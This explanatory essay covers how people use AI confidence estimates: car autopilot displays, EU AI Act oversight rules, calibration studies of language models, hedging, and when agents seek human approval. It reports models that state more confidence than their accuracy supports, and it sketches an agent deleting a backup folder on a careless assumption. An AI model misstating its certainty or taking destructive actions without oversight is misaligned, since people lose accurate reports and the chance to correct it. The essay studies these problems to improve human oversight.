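Keeping the situation visible may matter more than the format of the confidence display. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of online reviews, found that a summary influenced people most when they saw it first, and that they were more sceptical of it when they saw it together with the reviews. A car's confidence value should therefore not cover the map or the camera view. But visibility alone isn't enough, since pathologists who could see the tissue still adopted some of an AI's errors.

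### Two displays for the same car

Suppose the car is approaching a motorway. One display replaces the camera view with a green light, "90% confident" and a countdown, which the driver can read in about a second. Self-driving starts after five seconds unless she cancels. She has actual control for those five seconds, but the display gives her no reason to use it, and the manufacturer has decided when the light turns green.

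A display that supports her judgement would start before she sets off. It first prompts her to say whether she would let the car drive on the motorway today. Then it shows that the car needed no help on 90 of 100 similar trips. It also shows that the road is dry, traffic is light, the lane markings are worn after one junction, and the car has received no updates on road closures since six o'clock. The map stays visible, the buttons for self-driving and manual driving are the same size, and a line marks the confidence threshold she has chosen. This takes perhaps 15 seconds and some thought.

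In the earlier example, looking for spray saved a driver 0.155 units per trip at 90% confidence, where 1 unit was the tedium of a needless manual drive. If that drive lasts 20 minutes, the saving equals about three minutes of tedium, so spending 15 seconds looking is worthwhile.

The car could show her the full display only when its confidence is between about 68% and 97.6%, because outside that range a look couldn't change her decision and would waste the 15 seconds. For the driver with a child in the back seat, the range would be about 98% to 99.9%. An occasional full display outside this range would help her stay in practice.

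### When fast work justifies less checking

In some jobs, checking everything costs more than the mistakes it prevents. Suppose a machine sorts 10,000 parcels an hour, 99% of them correctly, and rerouting a missorted parcel costs £2. A worker who earns £15 an hour catches 80% of the errors and takes five seconds to check each parcel. Each check then costs about 2.1p but saves an average of only 1.6p (1% × 80% × £2). Checking every parcel would also take 14 workers.

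If the machine gives a calibrated confidence estimate for each parcel, the workers should check only those below about 98.7%. By the same calculation, they would need to check far more if a mistake cost £2,000 or nobody could correct it later. The company should also check a random sample of the high-confidence parcels, because otherwise it wouldn't notice if the machine's calibration got worse.

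Mistakes made under a tight deadline may still be serious. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists relied more on the AI when they had to hurry. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who followed the instructions took 92 seconds longer per case when they gave their own assessment first. That would add 46 minutes to a day with 30 patients. A hospital that can't spare this time for every patient could spend it on the doubtful cases, instead of rushing every check.

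Cohen and colleagues calculated how a rule of this kind would have performed on the visual puzzles. The rule accepted the AI's answer when the AI's top probability was much higher than its second-highest, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%, although people would have corrected slightly fewer of the AI's errors. The researchers applied the rule to answers they had already collected, so the rule still needs to be tested with new people.

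### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require some of these design choices. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use for recruitment or credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to

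- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions,
- stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system advises people who make the decision,
- interpret its output correctly,
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output, and
- intervene or stop it safely.

The article doesn't require a confidence estimate for each piece of advice, or tell designers whether people should make their own judgement first. A warning about automation bias in the manual may not be enough to satisfy the second point, because people in the meal experiment relied less on wrong advice only when the procedure was changed. A recruitment tool that ranks applicants, highlights the top one and asks for a single click would let a manager override it but give them little help in deciding when to.

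The law does require independent checks for one use, the remote identification of people from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars or marine equipment, which have their own EU safety laws, but the Commission must take its requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws. The EU has postponed the requirements for other systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts.

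## What changes when the AI is a language model or an agent?

The self-driving car shows its confidence in a fixed place on a screen. A chatbot built on a language model, a system that generates text, usually gives no confidence number, so users have to judge from the wording how likely an answer is to be right. Often the only relevant facts they have are those in the answer. A language model working as an agent carries out a task over many steps, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages, and the person in charge may see only a few of those steps.

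### Percentages, hedges, repeated answers and tone

A language model can state its confidence as a percentage when a user asks for one, or hedge with phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". It generates both in the same way as the rest of its text, so neither has to come from a calculation of how likely the answer is to be right.

Researchers can get a different estimate by putting the same question to the model several times and checking whether the answers agree. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes one such measure, semantic entropy. Software groups the answers by meaning and, in the simplest version, computes

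H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If nine of ten answers name one town and the tenth names another, H is about 0.33. If the ten answers split evenly among five towns, it is about 1.61. Ten answers take about ten times as much computing as one, and the measure can't detect a mistake that the model repeats every time.

An answer with no percentage or hedge still conveys confidence through its tone. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer, depending on how it began:

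| Opening words | Relied on |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the shares are multiples of 4%, so each probably comes from about 25 judgements, and small differences between them mean little. But people relied on "I would answer it's", which doesn't mention confidence, as often as on "I'm fairly sure it's", so they seem to treat a plain answer as a fairly confident one. Plain answers are also common. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ulmer and colleagues, who found that models hedge little because they tend to favour helpfulness and decisiveness.

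### Does the stated confidence match the results?

The confidence percentages that language models state are too high on average, but the error depends on the question. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including o3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 3.1. Across six sets of questions, the models' average confidence was 88%, but they got 79% of the answers right. They were overconfident on hard logic questions and underconfident on easy science questions, the same pattern people show.

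One of the six sets varied the difficulty without changing the kind of question. Given a person's sex and an age they had already reached, the model had to guess their age at death and state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the truth. Michael and colleagues took the true probabilities from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. Over all the questions in this set, the average confidence of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was close to their score (53.5% and 54.2%). Ordinary chat models had an average confidence of 66.5% and a score of 52.8%.

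*ConfidenceBench*, by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), covers 15 models, some of them newer: five versions of GPT-5, six Claude models up to Opus 4.6 and four Gemini models up to 3.1 Pro Preview. Each answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions three times and stated a probability for each answer. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer at 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Somebody who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875 on average.

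Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard setting, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

The researchers treat this score as a measure of calibration, but it also depends on how well the stated probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that always gave 50% confidence and was right half the time would be perfectly calibrated, yet it would score 0.25, worse than the guesser. A score above 0.1875 therefore doesn't prove poor calibration, but a score above 0.25, like Flash-Lite's, does, because no perfectly calibrated model can score that high.

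These tests made the models state their confidence as a number. The wording of ordinary prose is a much weaker signal of whether an answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, but a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would still have been misled 40% of the time. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, hedging identifies the wrong one only 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance.

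Some questions in that study left out essential context, as "Who won the final?" does when no particular final has been mentioned. The models attempted 471 answers to such questions, but stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context before answering in only 27. In the other answers, a reader who had a different context in mind would have had no warning.

A language model's internal numbers may indicate its errors better than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these numbers contain a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that the stated confidence is almost unrelated to that signal. Adjusting the internal numbers brought the two closer together and reduced the calibration error. This adjustment requires access to the model's internals, which developers have but people using a chat window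 don't.

### What people do with a model's confidence

A language model's internal probabilities are a better guide to whether its answers are right than people's estimates are. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people in the United States to estimate how likely answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were to be right. Participants saw the model's answer and explanation but not its internal probability. Given one right and one wrong answer, the internal probability was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, compared with about 59% to 60% for people's estimates.

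Steyvers and colleagues then varied the hedging and the length of the explanations. People put less trust in answers that began with "I am not sure". They trusted long explanations more than short ones, though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

When the researchers looked only at cases where the hedging happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were considerably better, but their own answers to the questions were not. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments replaced the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A good warning helped them see that an answer was doubtful, but most lacked the knowledge to find a better one.

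An earlier experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), found that a hedge can improve decisions. In it, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine that used a language model. When the search engine's answers included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less and gave more accurate answers themselves, though some overreliance remained. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

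Hedges also have to appear in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers first put hedges on exactly the turns of a joint task where the AI was wrong. Acceptance of these wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of right ones hardly changed. But a real system can't identify exactly which of its turns are wrong. When the researchers placed the hedges according to the system's own uncertainty, some errors had no hedge, and people accepted those slightly more often than before, at 62% instead of 56%. This may be chance, but people might plausibly trust an unhedged answer more once they have seen the system hedge.

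#### A quiz with AI teammates

Experienced users may pay little attention to confidence scores. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 quiz players who competed in teams. Each team had two AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On bonus questions, a team agreed on an answer, then saw both AIs' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before giving a final answer.

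The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time, so the players were doing more than copying. But confidence scores contributed little to the improvement. One of the researchers watched recordings and found that teams cited agreement between AIs in 54.8% of their revisions, their own knowledge in 35% and a confidence score in 2.2%. When they followed a confidence score, they were right 52.3% of the time, though this figure can only be based on a few dozen decisions.

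The players had good reason to ignore the confidence scores, because the systems came from different developers and their scores were not comparable. One question was which element lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. The correct answer is nitrogen, element 7, because boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9. The team had already answered nitrogen and kept that answer.

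On another question, one AI agreed with the players' answer at 95% confidence, and another gave a different answer at 80%. The players correctly switched to the second AI's answer because its explanation cited the question's wording. Players abandoned wrong answers at a 12% higher rate when explanations cited specific clues. This is a correlation, and Gor and colleagues point out that the AIs may have written better explanations for easier questions.

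Agreement was a less reliable guide to the correct answer than its popularity suggests. When one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the correct answer was also available, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Two language models can also make the same mistake because developers train them on much of the same text.

#### One assistant for many tasks

The driver can learn how her car performs on roads, but a chatbot might correct her grammar, plan her holiday and interpret a photograph within ten minutes, with a different error rate for each. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people these three kinds of task with a simulated AI whose accuracy was fixed for each kind. People carried their expectations from one task to the next. For every 10 points more accurate they believed the AI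 to be at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. They then corrected their expectations only about half as fast as the evidence warranted. Somebody impressed by an assistant's grammar may therefore trust the train times it gives too much for a while.

### When the answer is also the evidence

Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together often has nothing to check the answer against, whereas a driver can look at the road and a radiologist can look at the X-ray. The model has selected and summarised the evidence, so the user may not know which sources it left out or whether the summary is accurate. She asked because she didn't know the answer, so she also can't easily judge the case before seeing the advice.

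An omission is especially hard to notice. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and a dinner party, with optional advice from ChatGPT. The researchers had removed one key step from each piece of advice. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they tended not to check it thoroughly and missed key information. In a second study, people randomly assigned to receive advice ended up more confident in both the AI and themselves.

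A confidence estimate for the whole text would not have shown them the gap, because every step in the advice could have been correct. A long answer can also mix established facts with guesses. *U-Lens* (2026) therefore looks at how to help users find the doubtful parts of a long answer and decide what to do about them, instead of giving the whole answer one label.

Suppose a driver asks a chatbot whether a mountain pass will be open tonight. A fluent answer would be "Yes, the pass is open, and the drive takes about two hours." A more useful one might be:

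> The answer is probably yes, at about 80%. The road authority's notice from 9 this morning lists no closures, but I found nothing newer, and snow is forecast from 6 p.m. I'd check the authority's live map before leaving the valley, because there is nowhere to turn round after that.

The second answer gives a probability, the evidence for it and a check that could settle the matter. If it is already snowing, the driver has information the AI lacks and can see that the morning notice is out of date. She can also decide that 80% isn't enough with a child in the back seat. The 80% may be badly calibrated, but that matters less because she can check the map.

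The stated reasons need checking too. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer. The notice may have played no part in producing the 80%, but the driver can check whether it exists by trying to open it. A source she can open is therefore more useful than a fluent account of the model's reasoning.

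### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated, to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where relevant, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic also wants Claude to protect people's ability to reason for themselves by offering balanced views and encouraging independent thinking. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, since someone who asks for code, for example, may not want a programming lesson.

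OpenAI's Model Spec says models should mention uncertainty when it would or should change what the user does. It also ranks the possible results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't include how much worse each result is, so it isn't enough to determine how doubtful an answer has to be before a hedge is worthwhile. OpenAI also wants its models to help people make their own decisions without steering them towards an agenda.

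The measured behaviour matches these aims only in part. In *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 shared the best score but expressed less confidence than its results justified on all four kinds of question. The models had to give a number for their confidence after every question, so the results are little guide to how any of them hedge when nobody asks. The test also can't show whether users think for themselves. To measure that, researchers would have to watch what users check, or have them do a similar task later without the model.

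### Where developers want to keep the decision

With an agent, it also matters who decides whether its work takes effect. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked software developers at Microsoft what they did and did not want AI to do in their work. Three language models sorted 1,535 responses from 448 developers onto a five-level scale, and two researchers checked a sample. At the third level, the AI may produce the work, but it takes effect only after a person signs off. In 74% of responses, the developers would allow the AI no more than that. In another 10%, they would let it go ahead unless a person stopped it, and in 16% they would let it act with minimal human involvement.

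In their answers, developers gave AI the most freedom in testing and security checks, and the least in mentoring, communication and design. Those who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. One explained that "marking my approval puts my name on it". Developers were also less willing to give up the required sign-off on tasks they saw as part of their professional identity, but more willing to give it up on more demanding tasks.

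So accountability and the wish to keep a decision for oneself had separate effects here, and they might also be separate reasons why people look at the situation, the question raised earlier. The effects were modest. People who felt one standard deviation more accountable had 18% lower odds of letting AI produce the work. The survey also covered only one company and recorded what people said they would accept, not what they approved in practice.

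### What a person needs to see before approving

Suppose an agent has to free up space on a company's server. It asks to delete a folder called "old backups" and reports 95% confidence that nobody needs it. To approve this sensibly, the person in charge needs to know what the agent will delete, when somebody last opened it and whether another copy exists. To redirect the agent, she needs to see its plan and assumptions early on, such as the assumption that anything with "old" in its name is disposable. To stop it, she needs a control that works immediately and a record of what the agent has already done, because a partial deletion may do more harm than a complete one.

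High confidence in each step can also hide the risk that the whole task will fail. If an agent has to get 50 steps right and each has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, provided the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. A person who saw an accurate 99% before every step could easily overestimate the agent's chance of finishing the task without an error.

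Whether the agent should ask depends mainly on how hard a mistake would be to undo. Suppose replacing the folder's contents would take ten hours, answering the agent's question takes three minutes, and the person would catch a mistake 80% of the time. If the chance of a mistake is 5%, asking saves an average of 24 minutes (5% × 80% × 600). If the agent instead moves the folder to a bin from which anyone can restore it in ten minutes, asking saves only 0.4 minutes, less than the time needed to answer, so the agent should go ahead. The agent should ask when its confidence is below about 99.4% in the first case and below about 62% in the second.

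Anthropic gives Claude similar guidance in the constitution. On long tasks, Claude should avoid losing time to waiting, for example by making its choices clear and reversible and continuing with other work. But Anthropic thinks a pause is most likely to be worth the delay when Claude is about to take a potentially destructive action.

### When approval becomes routine

The calculation assumes the person reads the question. If she has seen hundreds of harmless requests and now catches only 10% of mistakes, asking before the irreversible deletion saves three minutes on average, exactly as much time as asking takes. Asking more often can therefore make each question less useful.

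Research on visual search supports this worry. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Dangerous requests from a good agent should also be rare.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of requests for permission. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the high rate alone isn't evidence of inattention. In a separate analysis that February, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

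Anthropic interprets the figures as showing that people move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. This could be a better use of their attention, as when a driver checks for a flooded underpass without reassessing the whole trip. But the interruptions don't show how many mistakes the users missed, and the figures come from the company that sells the agent.

Choudhuri and colleagues worry that required approval will turn into rubber-stamping, particularly if developers no longer do enough of the work themselves to judge it. They suggest holding people accountable for how they review the work as well as for the finished product. A company could also test how carefully people read requests by occasionally inserting a harmless one that they ought to refuse, such as a request to delete a dummy folder labelled "do not delete". If most users approve it, the company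 should send them fewer requests and let the agent act without approval when it can easily undo the action.
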